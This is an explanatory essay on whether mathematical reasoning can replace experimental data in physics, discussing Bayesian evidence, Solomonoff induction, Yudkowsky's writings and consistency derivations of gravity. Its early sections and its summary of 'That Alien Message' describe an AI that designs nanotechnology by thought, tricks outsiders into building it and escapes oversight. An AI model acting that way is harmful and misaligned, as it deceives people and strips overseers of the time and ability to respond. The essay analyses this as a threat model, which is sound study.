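# Whether mathematical power can substitute for experimental data in physics

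## What it would mean to replace experiments with mathematics

Physicists learn about the world by measuring it and by working out mathematically what their theories imply. Some writers on artificial intelligence think that a mind far better at mathematics than any human would need very little measurement. From a handful of observations, or from the data people have already collected, it could infer the laws of physics and then work out what machines those laws allow. In the boldest version of this claim, which the blogger titotal restates in order to argue against it, a superintelligence (an AI well beyond human ability in nearly everything) that has seen three frames of a falling apple already ranks Newton's law of gravity near the top of its list of candidates.

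Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a milder claim in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for a result, but argue that thinking "trades off against the need for experimental results". A good enough reasoner may notice that old observations already contain the answer, or think of a quicker test. It may also run many messy tests at once and untangle the results afterwards, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. Even the apple version starts from an observation, so the disagreement is over how few observations are enough, and for what purpose.

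The answer matters for estimates of the danger from AI because experiments can take days or years and usually need equipment and people, who may notice what is going on or refuse to help. If an AI needed many rounds of trial and error to build a new technology, its overseers would have time to respond. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to be lethal, does not assume they would have that time. He expects minds much smarter than human ones to learn from less evidence, and he describes an AI that designs molecular machinery by thought and gets outsiders to do the little physical work that remains, so it needs no laboratory of its own. If thought cannot do that much, an AI could still develop dangerous technology, but it would take longer and be easier to detect.

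### Three tasks that look alike

People who talk about mathematics replacing experiment may have any of three tasks in mind, and the case for replacement is much better for some than for others.

Law-finding means inferring from observations which equations govern the world. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked through Tycho Brahe's records of the planets' positions and found that the planets move in ellipses. He needed the records because mathematics alone gives no reason to expect an ellipse rather than some other curve. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, contrast fitting equations to data with another approach. In their view, Einstein started from abstract principles, constructed a theory that satisfied them, and only then looked for an empirical check. They knew of no AI discovery that rested on a new principle of that kind.

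Derivation means working out what follows from equations already accepted. In 1916 the astronomer Karl Schwarzschild published a solution of Einstein's new equations of gravity for a single round mass. He used no new measurements, yet the solution turned out to describe black holes, which nobody had observed. Shalyt and colleagues class it as technically just a particular solution, but one that changed how physicists understood the whole theory. Derivation can therefore reveal something new about the world, but only if the equations are right, and physicists still need observations to check the result.

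The remaining task is to prove that an accepted theory is mathematically sound, or to find where it breaks down. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to fluids, to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. The equations date from the nineteenth century, but for roughly 90 years mathematicians did not know whether they allow a flow that starts smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof, found by the company's AI, that a fluid initially at rest, under a smooth external force, can do so while its energy stays finite.

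The Navier–Stokes proof does not change how aircraft fly. A real fluid cannot move infinitely fast, so the proof marks a point where the equations stop being a good model of the fluid and a physicist would have to follow the individual particles instead. The New York Times wrote in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* that the problem has "no clear practical value" and that experts do not expect real water to explode. There is also a question of whether Yang–Mills theory, the type of quantum theory that describes the forces in the Standard Model, is mathematically sound. Answering such questions does not require experiments because they are about equations.

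### What physicists know and what they have to measure

Modern physics rests mainly on two theories. General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime and covers planets, stars and the universe as a whole. Quantum mechanics covers atoms and anything smaller, and it generally predicts the probabilities of outcomes instead of a definite outcome. Physicists built the Standard Model, the tested theory of all known particles and every force except gravity, on quantum mechanics. It took shape in the early 1970s and has since explained almost all experimental results, according to *Standard Model*, an introduction from the European particle physics laboratory CERN.

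It also has free parameters, numbers that the theory does not predict and that somebody must measure. A physicist can use the Standard Model to calculate how likely a given collision is to produce a given result. The same physicist cannot use it to calculate how heavy the fundamental particles are, as CERN points out in an article on precision measurements. The top quark is tens of thousands of times heavier than the up quark, and nobody knows why. Adams (2019), in *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe*, gives the full list:

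| What physicists have to measure | How many numbers |
|---|---|
| Masses of the six quarks and of the electron, muon and tau | 9 |
| Mass of the Higgs boson, and the strength of the Higgs field in empty space | 2 |
| Mixing among the quarks (how readily one kind turns into another) | 4 |
| Strengths of the three forces | 3 |
| An angle in the theory of the strong force | 1 |
| **Total without neutrino masses and mixing** | **19** |
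| Neutrino masses | 3 |
| Mixing among the neutrinos | 4 |
| **Total** | **26** |

"About 26" is a fair summary, though other counts differ a little. *Modelling electroweak interactions at lepton colliders* (2026) lists at least 18 parameters, because it omits the strong-force angle, plus nine more for neutrinos, because it includes two extra phases that matter only if neutrinos are their own antiparticles.

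Mathematics does save some measuring here. The Standard Model relates certain parameters, so theorists can calculate the Higgs boson's expected mass from the measured masses of the W boson and the top quark, then compare it with the measured value. A deeper theory might reduce the number of parameters that must be measured much further, but Adams calls this a hope "not yet realized".

All 26 numbers on the list, written to ten digits each, would take up fewer than 900 bits, less than a text message. They are hard to measure because most of them have almost no visible effect on ordinary surroundings. Measuring the top quark's mass, for example, required a collider, and Adams notes that this mass plays little role in everyday life. For stars, planets and living things, he uses only seven numbers: the masses of the electron, the up quark and the down quark, and the strengths of the four forces,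 including gravity.

Physicists have no established theory of quantum gravity or dark matter. A theory of quantum gravity would unite general relativity with quantum mechanics. Gravity between single particles is so weak that particle physicists can safely ignore it, but this also means that their experiments offer little guidance toward such a theory. Dark matter is unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravitational pull, and the Standard Model does not explain what it is.

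Dark energy is the name for whatever makes the expansion of the universe speed up. Its cause is still unknown, as Astronomy reported in *Dark Energy Survey releases Year 6 results* (2026). According to Adams, its observed value is smaller than some theoretical expectations by about 120 orders of magnitude. Berkeley Lab (2025) reported signs from DESI, a survey of how matter is spread across the universe, that dark energy changes over time. The signs grew stronger when the survey's dataset more than doubled. If they hold up, survey data will have shown that the simplest account, in which dark energy is constant, is wrong.

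An AI that wanted to build molecular machines could ignore all of these unknowns. It also wouldn't need to rediscover the known laws, since it could read them in a textbook. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* accepts that the Standard Model may well describe every detail of a working nanobot, but argues that nobody can in practice simulate large physical systems from it, so scientists still describe many complex systems with models that they check against experiments. If that is right, the AI-risk scenario depends much more on deriving the consequences of known laws than on discovering laws.

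### Prior, likelihood and Bayes' rule

To say how much an observation is worth, both sides of the argument need some account of evidence, and the usual one is Bayes' rule. The prior is the probability that a reasoner gives a hypothesis before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of getting those data if the hypothesis is true. With two rival hypotheses, A and B, the rule for the new probability of A is:

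(prior of A × likelihood under A) ÷ (prior of A × likelihood under A + prior of B × likelihood under B)

An astronomer in 1915 might have given Einstein's new theory of gravity a probability of 0.1 and Newton's 0.9 (all the probabilities in this example are invented). Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts, and Einstein's theory gives the right figure. The astronomer puts the likelihood of the observed orbit at 0.9 if Einstein is right and at 0.01 if Newton is right, allowing for the chance that undiscovered matter near the Sun causes the extra turning. The observation then raises the probability of Einstein's theory from 0.1 to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.009), or about 0.91.

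Astronomers had recorded Mercury's motion before Einstein proposed general relativity, and scientists tend to discount a theory's success in explaining old observations. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the rule that only new observations count as a crutch for people prone to hindsight bias and cheating. Bayes' rule supports them, because it doesn't include the date of a measurement. But the likelihood of 0.9 is justified only if nobody adjusted the theory to fit Mercury. A new observation, like the bending of starlight that astronomers photographed during the 1919 eclipse, removes that worry.

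The same arithmetic also shows the limits of mathematical skill. If the astronomer had started by giving Einstein's theory one chance in a million, the Mercury data would have raised its probability only to about one in eleven thousand. An astronomer who had never thought of the theory could not have raised its probability at all. And if two theories give the data the same likelihood, the data don't change the odds between them. Philosophers use the term underdetermination for cases where several theories fit all the available data. A better mathematician can think up more hypotheses, calculate their likelihoods more exactly, and throw out any that contradict themselves, but choosing among the rest requires either a good argument about priors or another observation.

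Yudkowsky puts the limit on learning very high. He writes that each bit of information can eliminate at most half of the probability spread over all the hypotheses. Strictly, this holds on average, since a surprising answer can eliminate more. At that rate, the answers to twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions would pick out one hypothesis from a million, and even a short video contains vastly more than twenty bits. But a bit that every remaining hypothesis predicts equally well eliminates nothing, so a camera could record millions of such bits without narrowing the choice.

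### Mathematical power is no longer hypothetical

Until recently, this was a thought experiment about a hypothetical mathematician. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reported separate computer checks of both the original statement and a more general one. The Navier–Stokes proof had come in September. About 10,000 AI agents working together produced it within 88 hours of the project's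 start, and translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Scientific American noted that this was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, and the European Mathematical Society called the announcement a milestone in the history of mathematics in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026).

This ability is already very useful for derivations in physics. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test that the physicist Suvrat Raju built from unpublished results, each about a day's work for a leading specialist. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of less than $3 per correct answer. Raju thinks the test has roughly reached the ceiling of "well-defined calculations that people can do".

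Finding laws is less well defined than proving theorems. A proof starts from fixed axioms, and Shalyt and colleagues point out that Lean can verify that a conclusion follows from them but offers no way to tell when the axioms themselves need replacing. In physics the laws serve as the axioms, and they are often what is in doubt. To find out what is holding physics back, Shalyt and colleagues suggest training an AI on nothing later than 1911, giving it the observations of that time, and seeing whether it arrives at principles like Einstein's. If AI systems could rediscover old theories under such conditions but still found no new ones, a lack of intelligence would be a poor explanation. The remaining theories might instead be too complicated to find or impossible to test with any experiment now available.

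## The view that data are plentiful and intelligence is scarce

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people have nearly always had more evidence than they knew how to use. He argued this in a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*, about a civilisation with very little data and a great deal of time to think about it.

### A message in the stars

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to change brightness, about one per second, each by a factor of exactly 256. Each change carries one bit because the star either brightens or dims. The changes stop after a month and a half and 4,194,304 bits.

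That number is 32 × 512 × 256, and people work out the layout from regularities in the bits. Neighbouring groups of 32 bits are nearly alike, and after 16,384 bits the sequence starts again almost unchanged, so the message looks like a grid of 256 rows with 512 groups in each. But it changes faster in one direction than the other, which an ordinary flat picture would not do. After years of work, two explanations remain. One group of researchers thinks the grid is a projection, like a photograph, of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. Another group thinks it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that a fixed rule updates step by step.

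Nobody can experiment on the senders' world, so researchers test their ideas on data they have held back. They show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits fit small movements of objects in the 3+2 dimensional space, but they don't fit any of the leading automaton theories. The third grid arrives a decade later and shows how the movements speed up and slow down, so researchers have to make major revisions to their equations. The fourth adds little, and the fifth, sixth and seventh look almost exactly as expected.

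The seven grids total about 3.7 megabytes, roughly the size of one phone photo. In the story, humanity stands for an AI, and the senders, who turn out to be slow and not very bright, stand for its programmers. Humanity does half a billion years of thinking in three of the senders' days. By the end of those three days, it has talked its way onto the senders' internet and tricked someone there into mixing the chemicals for its first nanomachines.

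Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein got only a tiny fraction of what he could have out of the evidence of his senses. He writes that a Bayesian superintelligence connected to a webcam would invent general relativity by the time it saw the third frame of a falling apple. It might consider Newtonian mechanics more likely, but general relativity would be "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". It might even guess the theory from the first frame, if that frame showed how a blade of grass bends.

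This is a weaker claim than the one titotal set out to refute, in which the superintelligence gives Newton's law a high probability and Einstein's theory a decently high one. It may be too weak to be interesting. A mind with enough time could write down every short theory before observing anything, and general relativity would be among them. The claim is substantive only if the frames help move general relativity up the list, or if the theory starts near the top.

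The story can't settle that, because Yudkowsky decided that the 3+2 dimensional guess would turn out right. Some early readers also objected that the characters can already compare the message with their own universe and have centuries of experiments behind them. He answers that mathematicians invent the necessary ideas anyway. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein needed it, and people who had never seen a three-dimensional scene projected onto a flat surface would still have invented projections. Even so, his characters can't do everything by thought. After millennia of analysis, they still don't fully know the senders' physics. They later learn more from a handful of the senders' physics papers than the senders did, and they need the senders' laboratories to build anything.

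### How much evidence Einstein must have had

Yudkowsky had already written about Einstein in *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007). When a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the 1919 eclipse observations contradicted general relativity, he replied that he would feel sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky uses arithmetic to argue that this reply was less foolhardy than it sounds.

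Suppose there are a hundred million possible theories, all equally likely at first. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds of the right theory against the rest, so it takes about 27 bits to raise its probability above 50%. A test that a wrong theory passes only one time in a million provides about 20 bits, and about a hundred wrong theories would still pass it. With 34 bits, the right theory's probability is above 99%. Most of the evidence is therefore needed to make the theory a serious candidate, and only about seven more bits make it nearly certain. Yudkowsky repeats the point in *Faster Than Science* (2008), where he argues that it takes far more evidence to bring a hypothesis to someone's attention than to confirm it afterwards.

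Einstein found the right equations, so Yudkowsky concludes that he must already have had the evidence for them, whether or not he could have listed it. If it took 29.3 bits of evidence to single out general relativity, it would be a strange coincidence for Einstein to have picked up exactly 29.5 bits from his reading. He probably had far more, because human brains waste so much of the information they take in.

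An early commenter, apparently the economist Robin Hanson, replied that most theorists wrongly think they have the right theory, so Einstein may just have been the lucky one. On Yudkowsky's own numbers, if a thousand theorists each guess at random among a hundred million theories, the chance that any of them is right is roughly one in a hundred thousand, so luck alone can't explain Einstein's success. It can explain part of it, because a thousand guesses are worth about ten bits. If each theorist had 17 bits of real evidence, one of the thousand would probably find the right theory, but that person would be justified in giving it a probability of only about 0.1%. Being right is therefore weaker evidence of having had good grounds than Yudkowsky suggests. In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), he answers that Einstein succeeded several times in a row, which rules out pure chance. He also concedes that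 history remembers whoever got there first on the least evidence, which makes this way of working look more reliable than it is.

*Einstein's Speed* also explains where the evidence could have come from. By Yudkowsky's account, Einstein looked for what the known laws of physics had in common and wrote down the simplest law of gravity with the same character, rather than searching for a formula that fitted the orbits of the planets. For instance, physicists already accepted that nobody in a closed room can tell how fast the room is moving, and Einstein wanted acceleration to be relative as well. In Bayesian terms, his prior covered the kinds of law a universe might have, so what he knew about light and electricity also counted as evidence about gravity.

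Yudkowsky imagines another Earth where physicists keep patching Newton's theory. They find general relativity only after they have measured bent starlight and clocks that run faster at high altitude, and they are sure that nobody could have found it sooner. But Yudkowsky understated how much evidence Einstein needed when he wrote that Einstein made no mistake that required further evidence to correct. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in the comments that a wrong prediction for Mercury's orbit had helped Einstein abandon a mistaken approach he had long pursued, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

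This account of Einstein supports the general view more than the claim about the apple. Einstein could learn the character of physical law because he knew many laws, whereas a mind that has seen only three frames of video knows none. An AI that had read all the physics published by 1911, as in the test that Shalyt and colleagues propose, would be much closer to Einstein's position.

### Solomonoff induction

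Yudkowsky measures Einstein, and the people in his story, against an ideal called Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff began to develop in the 1960s. A survey of its history and philosophy, *An Introduction to Induction from an AIT View*, describes it as a combination of Bayesian reasoning with algorithmic information theory. In that theory, the complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For a stream of bits, such as the output of a webcam, the method works as follows:

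1. Take every program that gives a probability for the next bit when supplied with the bits so far. Each of them is a hypothesis about where the stream comes from.
2. Give each hypothesis a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Every extra bit of length halves the weight.
3. When a bit arrives, multiply each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that bit. This is Bayes' rule.
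4. To predict the next bit, average the predictions of all the hypotheses in proportion to their current weights.

No machine can do this, because there are infinitely many programs and no general procedure can identify the ones that will run forever without giving an answer.

If the process behind the stream is one of the hypotheses, with length K, the ideal method's expected total error over an endless stream is at most (ln 2 / 2)K, or about 0.35K. The error at each bit is the square of the difference between the probability the method gives to a 1 and the true probability.

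The proof relies on the average including the true hypothesis, with a starting weight of 2^(−K). The probability that the method gives to any sequence, however long, is therefore at least 2^(−K) times the true probability. This means the natural logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the method's is at most K ln 2. Each prediction whose probability is off by an amount e adds at least 2e² to the expected value of this logarithm, so the expected sum of the squared errors is at most half of K ln 2.

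If K is 8,000 bits (one kilobyte), the limit on total squared error is about 2,800. Predicting 50% when the answer is certain adds a squared error of 0.25, so an ideal reasoner could do this about 11,000 times in total. An uncompressed picture with a million pixels has 24 million bits. If the whole process behind a video took only a kilobyte to describe, an ideal reasoner would predict it almost perfectly long before the end of the first frame.

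But the guarantee concerns predictions of the stream, and more than one law can predict it well. Under Bayes' rule, two laws that predict the same pixels keep the same relative weights however much video arrives. Newton's theory and Einstein's predict falls that differ by far less than a pixel, so the ideal reasoner could watch apples forever, predict every frame, and still have only its prior to choose between them. The choice would matter to anyone building a satellite navigation system, which has to allow for the effect of gravity on clocks.

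Yudkowsky accepts that some data are uninformative, and he would bet money, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence won't come close to the ideal. But he argues that the limit is very far above human performance. To illustrate the limit, he imagines someone with infinite computing power who simulates every universe with simple physics and looks for those that contain an Earth where the stars flicker in the right order. Anything in the message with the slightest connection to the senders' surroundings would then be a clue.

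### Is general relativity a simple theory?

Since a webcam can't separate Newton from Einstein, their order on the list depends on which theory is shorter. LessWrong readers argued about this in 2023 under *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple*, titotal's reply to the story. (titotal's own calculations about the apple come later.) One commenter observed that both theories predict, to a very good approximation, the same force between two masses: F = Gm₁m₂/r². Somebody who had measured that force would have no new reason to prefer either of them. titotal answered that Newton's theory takes far fewer symbols, is much easier to compute, and doesn't require spacetime to curve. The commenter replied with Einstein's equations, which fit on one line:

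Rμν − ½Rgμν + Λgμν = κTμν

The left side describes the curvature of spacetime. The term gμν gives distances and times, Rμν and R measure curvature, and Λ is a constant. The right side describes the matter and energy present, multiplied by another constant. On this view, people find Newton's theory simpler partly because they learn flat geometry as children and never count it as an assumption. A mind that had spent lifetimes on curved geometry might find general relativity at least as natural. The commenter acknowledged not having worked this out.

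titotal had also asked which theory anyone would rather program in order to simulate an apple falling in a room. The commenter thought this confused the effort of a calculation with the simplicity of a law. Physicists regard the theory of the strong nuclear force as elegant because its equation is short, although nobody knows how to solve that equation by computer in every case. Solomonoff's weights depend only on length, so a short program that would take longer than the age of the universe to run loses nothing for being slow.

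No neutral standard can settle the dispute, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. General relativity is short in a language with built-in commands for curved geometry, but in other languages the program has to define them first. Switching languages changes any length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the size of a translator between the two. Enough relevant data will outweigh that amount, but three frames of an apple contain no data that favour one theory of gravity over the other, so the choice between them depends on the language. titotal later accepted that general relativity could count as simpler for someone who knew what Einstein knew, though not for a mind with three pictures. The commenter chose not to defend the three-frame claim.

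Another commenter guessed that general relativity, or a quantum field theory such as the Standard Model, would take less than a kilobyte of Python code to write, while a few images supply a couple of megabytes. Even if the guess is ten times too low, there are still hundreds of bits of data for every bit of law. This is a good reason to think that a small amount of video could in principle be enough to learn a lot of physics.

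The comparison overstates how much evidence the video provides, because most of those megabytes record how light falls on one particular apple. A hypothesis 100 bits longer than its rival has to make the data 2^100 times more probable just to become as likely as the rival. It can do so only by predicting some pixels better, and general relativity doesn't predict any pixel of a falling apple noticeably better than Newtonian gravity does.

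One reader suggested a way around this, arguing that a purely Newtonian world could not contain apples or grass as we know them, since these depend on chemistry and nuclear reactions. A superintelligence that worked out which simple laws lead to living things could therefore count the apple's existence as evidence for modern physics, regardless of how it fell. The argument resembles Yudkowsky's search through simulated universes, and it would support quantum mechanics, which chemistry needs, much more than general relativity. titotal replied that the apple and grass pictured in the post were computer graphics, produced by code that included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

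### The cost of the camera

To predict pixels, a hypothesis needs bridge rules as well as a law of gravity. Bridge rules connect physical laws to what an observer or a camera records. The hypothesis also has to specify that a camera is taking pictures on an Earth-sized planet with apples on it. A commenter in the same discussion argued that all this takes far more bits to describe than the laws do. The K in the error bound covers the whole program, so a kilobyte for the laws alone is much too low an estimate of K.

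The objection was about AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter built on Solomonoff's method. AIXI penalises each bit of bridge rule the same as each bit of physical law, so it will accept more complicated laws if they simplify the bridge rules that connect them to the camera. The commenter guessed that, after a few frames of a falling apple, AIXI would mostly believe in laws more complicated than Newton's, with simpler bridge rules. At the extreme, the world might be just a flat grid of coloured squares with intricate rules for how the colours change. An agent that believed this would need hardly any bridge rules, because it would be seeing the world directly.

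The commenter who had proposed the kilobyte agreed that this was a good point but doubted that bridge rules took so much information to specify. Even a thousand extra items, each the size of Newtonian physics, could plausibly fit into a few megabytes, so general relativity, quantum field theory and a megabyte of bridge rules might still make a competitive hypothesis. They asked the critic how much video of an apple falling in a forest AIXI would need, adding that they found a gigabyte plausible and would be confused by an answer of a terabyte.

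A gigabyte is about half an hour of compressed high-definition video. That is far more than three frames but very little compared with the centuries of measurement that physicists needed, so Yudkowsky's general view could be right even if his example is wrong. The figure is only a guess. The same commenter said that a proper estimate would require working out the complexity of all the major theories and the amount of usable information in the video, which they had not tried to do. The camera and the planet also take equally long to describe whether Newton or Einstein is right, so bridge rules affect only whether either theory can do better than a description of coloured squares. More footage of the same kind would help with that, but it would not help to choose between the two theories.

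Another participant pointed out that an ordinary computer can't simulate most quantum systems in any reasonable time, so a mind with finite resources might never be able to check whether quantum field theory predicts the video. The defender replied that the mind wouldn't have to simulate everything. It could first build rough models of what happens in the scene, then look for simpler theories from which those models follow. If the same symmetries kept appearing in the rough models, it could search only among laws that have those symmetries.

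## The view that mathematical consistency nearly fixes the laws

Many physicists think the possible laws of physics are far fewer than the computable hypotheses that a reasoner following Solomonoff's method has to consider. According to special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time, the laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity. Most theories that somebody might write down contradict themselves if they have to obey both special relativity and quantum mechanics. A good enough mathematician could discard those theories without measuring anything. If only one theory of gravity survived, the mathematician could identify it without observing falling objects.

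Einstein came close to this view in a lecture at Oxford in June 1933, published as *On the Method of Theoretical Physics* (1934). He said that nature realises the simplest conceivable mathematical ideas, and that in a certain sense "pure thought can grasp reality, as the ancients dreamed". He also said that all knowledge of reality starts from experience and ends in it, so he did not mean that logic alone reveals facts about the world. But he thought observations could not determine a theory's basic concepts, since Newton's mechanics and general relativity rest on quite different ones and both agree with most of what people observe. Theorists therefore had to invent the concepts, in his view, and he advised them to look for the simplest equations that a given kind of mathematical object can satisfy.

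Einstein said this rule leads to general relativity and to Maxwell's equations, the nineteenth-century laws of electricity and magnetism. He also cited his recent work with Walther Mayer on objects they named semivectors, whose simplest equations seemed to explain why there are two kinds of elementary particle with opposite charges and different masses, the electron and the proton. But Valentin Bargmann showed in 1934 that semivectors were only combinations of objects physicists already used, and the proton later turned out to consist of quarks. Einstein had applied the same rule each time, so he could not have used it to tell which results to trust.

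### Dirac's equation and the positron

Paul Dirac went further than Einstein. In a 1963 magazine article, he wrote that it is "more important to have beauty in one's equations" than to have them fit experiment. His example was Erwin Schrödinger, who found an equation for the electron that obeyed relativity but held it back because it gave slightly wrong energies for hydrogen. Dirac thought Schrödinger should have trusted the equation, because the mismatch came from leaving out the electron's spin, the angular momentum a particle has even at rest. But physicists had learned about spin from the light that atoms emit, so this is also an example of physicists using data to correct a beautiful equation.

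Dirac's own equation for the electron, from 1928, is much better evidence for his view. In special relativity, a particle's energy E, momentum p and mass m obey

E² = (pc)² + (mc²)²

where c is the speed of light. Taking the square root gives a positive and a negative energy. Before quantum mechanics, physicists could ignore the negative one, because a particle that starts with positive energy never reaches it. A quantum particle can jump. Dirac looked for an equation in which energy appears only to the first power, and found that the electron's wave then needs four components. Two of them describe the electron's two spin directions, which earlier theorists had put in by hand. The other two have negative energy, so every electron ought to fall into those states and radiate energy without end.

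In 1930 Dirac suggested that electrons already fill all the negative-energy states. An empty state would look like a particle with positive charge. He first took these holes for protons, the only positive particles anyone knew. Robert Oppenheimer objected that if the holes were protons, ordinary atoms would destroy themselves almost at once, and Hermann Weyl showed that a hole must have exactly the mass of an electron. In 1931 Dirac accepted that his equation implied a new particle. Carl Anderson found this particle, now called the positron, the next year in photographs of cosmic-ray tracks, though he had not set out to test the prediction.

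Nobody had any evidence of antimatter when Dirac wrote his equation for the electron, and he took three years to accept that the equation implied it. A better reasoner might have accepted it much sooner. But experimenters had already discovered the electron and measured its mass, charge and spin before Dirac wrote the equation.

### Spin, and why massless particles are special

Dirac succeeded by combining relativity with quantum mechanics, and the strongest argument for the consistency view combines them to study forces. The argument depends on the spin of the particle that carries the force. Spin comes only in multiples of one half, in a natural unit. The Higgs boson has spin 0, the electron ½ and the photon (the particle of light) 1. The graviton, a hypothetical particle that would carry gravity, has spin 2. Whole-number spins can be pictured by how far a wave must turn around its direction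 of travel before it looks the same again, which is 360° for a light wave and 180° for a gravitational wave.

A particle with mass and spin j has 2j + 1 possible spin states. A massless particle has only two, with its spin pointing along or against its direction of flight. Relativity mixes space and time, so physicists still use four numbers to describe a photon's orientation, and part of that description is redundant. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about the redundant part, but their predictions must not depend on it. This requirement is very strict.

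Steven Weinberg (1964), in *Photons and Gravitons in S-Matrix Theory*, worked out the consequences. Besides relativity, he assumed a standard rule for how the mathematics of a collision splits into factors when a particle travels between two parts of it. His argument goes as follows:

1. Take any collision, and suppose that it also produces one extra massless particle with almost no energy.
2. Any of the particles going in or coming out could have emitted the extra one. The amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the probability, is therefore a sum with one term for each of them. Each term is proportional to that particle's coupling, meaning how strongly it emits the extra particle.
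3. Each term alone would give different probabilities to observers moving at different speeds. The differences have to cancel in the sum.

They cancel only if a certain total is the same before and after every possible collision:

| Spin of the extra particle | Total that must stay the same | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coupling | Charge is conserved |
| 2 | Coupling × momentum | All particles have the same coupling |
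| 3 | Coupling × momentum × momentum | The coupling is zero |

For spin 1, the coupling is electric charge, so the conservation of charge becomes a theorem. For spin 2, momentum is already conserved. If lead and wood coupled to gravity differently, the total momentum weighted by coupling would change in some collisions. They must therefore couple equally, so a body's weight is proportional to its mass and everything falls at the same rate. Weinberg derived this result, which Einstein had taken as a starting point. It also applies to gravitons, so they too must produce gravity.

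A long-range force carried by a spin-3 particle would require collisions to conserve the sum of each particle's coupling times the square of its momentum along any given direction. But two identical particles can meet head-on along an east–west line and leave along a north–south line. The squares of their east–west momenta add up to a positive number before the collision and to zero afterwards, so the totals match only if the coupling is zero. Weinberg concluded that particles with spin 3 or more may exist but can't produce long-range forces.

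### From a graviton to Einstein's equations

The fact that all bodies fall at the same rate is only part of general relativity. Weinberg derived Maxwell's and Einstein's equations in a 1965 sequel, and Stanley Deser's *Self-Interaction and Gauge Invariance* (1970) gave a particularly short derivation of Einstein's.

Deser starts with a non-interacting, massless spin-2 field in flat spacetime. Its equation is simple and consistent. To describe gravity, the field has to respond to matter, so the energy and momentum of matter go on the right-hand side of the equation. The left-hand side can only equal something conserved. But the field also acts on matter and exchanges energy with it, so the energy of matter alone is no longer conserved, and the equation becomes inconsistent.

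To fix this, a theorist can add the field's own energy to the right-hand side of its equation. The new term contributes more energy, which must also be added, and so on without end. The theorist must either include every term in the series or leave the field free, in which case it affects nothing else. Deser found variables in which the series stops after one extra term, and the result is Einstein's theory. All matter then moves as if spacetime were curved, and nobody can observe the flat spacetime from which the derivation began.

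The same reasoning gives Yang–Mills theory. Photons have no electric charge, so light passes through light almost undisturbed. Deser instead took three massless spin-1 fields that can turn into one another. These fields carry the kind of charge they respond to, so they must act on themselves as soon as matter with that charge is present. Adding one term makes the equations consistent and turns them into the Yang–Mills equations. In the Standard Model, Yang–Mills theory describes gluons, the carriers of the strong force. The argument requires nothing of spin-1 particles with mass, such as the W and Z bosons of the weak force, because a mass term can absorb the mismatch in the equations.

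Later proofs reach similar conclusions directly from scattering, without using fields. Benincasa and Cachazo (2007), in *Consistency Conditions On The S-Matrix Of Massless Particles*, showed that a large class of theories cannot have several kinds of interacting graviton. *Higher-spin massless S-matrices in four-dimensions* (2013) applied a further test and found that gravitons and gluons are unique and cannot couple to massless particles of higher spin.

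This bears on the dispute over whether general relativity is simpler than Newton's theory. A reasoner who already accepts special relativity can rule out Newton's theory, because its force acts instantly across any distance. General relativity follows from the assumption that there is a massless spin-2 particle that interacts with matter, and that assumption takes very few bits to specify. This is a better reason to rank general relativity highly than the length of its equation.

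### Did the theorists need to know the answer?

All of these derivations came after Einstein completed general relativity in 1915. When Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli wrote down the equation for a free spin-2 particle in 1939, they could recognise it as the weak-gravity form of Einstein's equations because his theory already existed.

Padmanabhan, in *From Gravitons to Gravity*, argues that the theorists were guided by already knowing the answer. The energy of a gravitational field has no unique definition, and each definition leads to a different theory, so theorists have to choose one. An early derivation by Robert Kraichnan relied on a term that equals zero in flat spacetime. Padmanabhan cannot imagine anyone guessing that term without knowing the result.

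Deser (2009), in *Gravity from self-interaction redux*, replied that choosing between the competing definitions of energy amounts to relabelling the field. But Barceló, Carballo-Rubio and Garay (2014), in *Unimodular gravity and general relativity from graviton self-interactions*, added up the infinite series and found a family of solutions. They could select one by requiring the finished theory to keep an altered form of the free field's symmetry. They got either general relativity or unimodular gravity, depending on which of two equivalent descriptions of the free field they started from. Unimodular gravity is a close relative of general relativity that treats the energy of empty space differently.

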